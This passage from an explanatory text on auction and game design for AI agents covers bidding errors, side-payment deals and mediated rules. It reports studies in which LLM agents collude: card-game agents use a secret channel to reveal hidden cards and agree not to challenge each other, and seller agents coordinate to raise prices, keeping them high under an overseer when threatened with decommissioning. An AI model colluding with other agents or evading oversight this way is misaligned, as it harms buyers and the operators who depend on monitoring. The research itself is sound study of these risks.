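The operator can make the right choice easier to see. Zhu and colleagues tested four older models, which bid between $0.50 and $5.30 too little on average in sealed-bid auctions. The shortfall fell to between $0.10 and $1.20 in an ascending auction, where the models only had to decide whether to stay in at each price. Telling them that a bid determines whether they win but not what they pay also reduced the average size of their errors, from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking them to think about what the other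 bidders would do made their bids worse.

The models' bids improved, but their explanations of them didn't. An operator who wants to know whether an agent understands the rules should therefore test how it behaves, and repeat the test whenever its model or the wording of the rules changes.

### Side payments and private contact

Participants can also pursue their interests through deals that the rule doesn't account for. Suppose Alice values an item at $100 and Bob values it at $90. If both bid honestly in a second-price auction, Alice pays $90 and gains $10. If she instead pays Bob $20 to bid nothing, she pays the seller nothing and gains $80, while Bob gains $20 and the seller loses $90. The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy is still correct, because it concerns only what one participant can gain by acting alone.

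Canetti and colleagues mention that an operator could also prove group strategyproofness, which means that no group can gain by misreporting together. But the usual definition doesn't account for payments within the group. A minimum price limits the seller's loss. With a $70 minimum here, the deal would cost the seller $20 instead of $90. Akbarpour and Li mention that keeping the winner's identity secret gives bidders a reason to break such deals. Publishing the reports to keep the operator honest has the opposite effect, because Alice can then check whether Bob kept his promise.

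Private contact between participants is a problem even without payments. The announced rule for Chicken depends on secrecy, but the drivers may tell each other what they heard. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) examined 31 card games in which two language-model agents used a secret channel. The agents revealed their hidden cards in 79.6% of their 1,869 messages, and 73.7% of the messages contained a pact not to challenge each other's plays.

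*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated metals market with five buyer agents and five seller agents. Sellers coordinated more and asked for higher prices when they could message each other. But their average total profit was lower with messages ($451) than without ($613), though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

Monitoring the sellers' messages lowered prices only when the sellers were under no special pressure. When an overseer could restrict their messages, the average trade price fell from $90.52 to $86.24. But when the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission agents with poor profit margins, the price was about $96 with or without the overseer.

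A mediator that can't prevent private contact can use a rule that doesn't depend on secrecy. In Chicken, it could toss a coin and tell one driver to dare and the other to yield, so that x = y = 1/2 and z = 0. Each driver then knows what the other heard, and still does best by obeying. Each driver's average payoff is 4.5 instead of 5.
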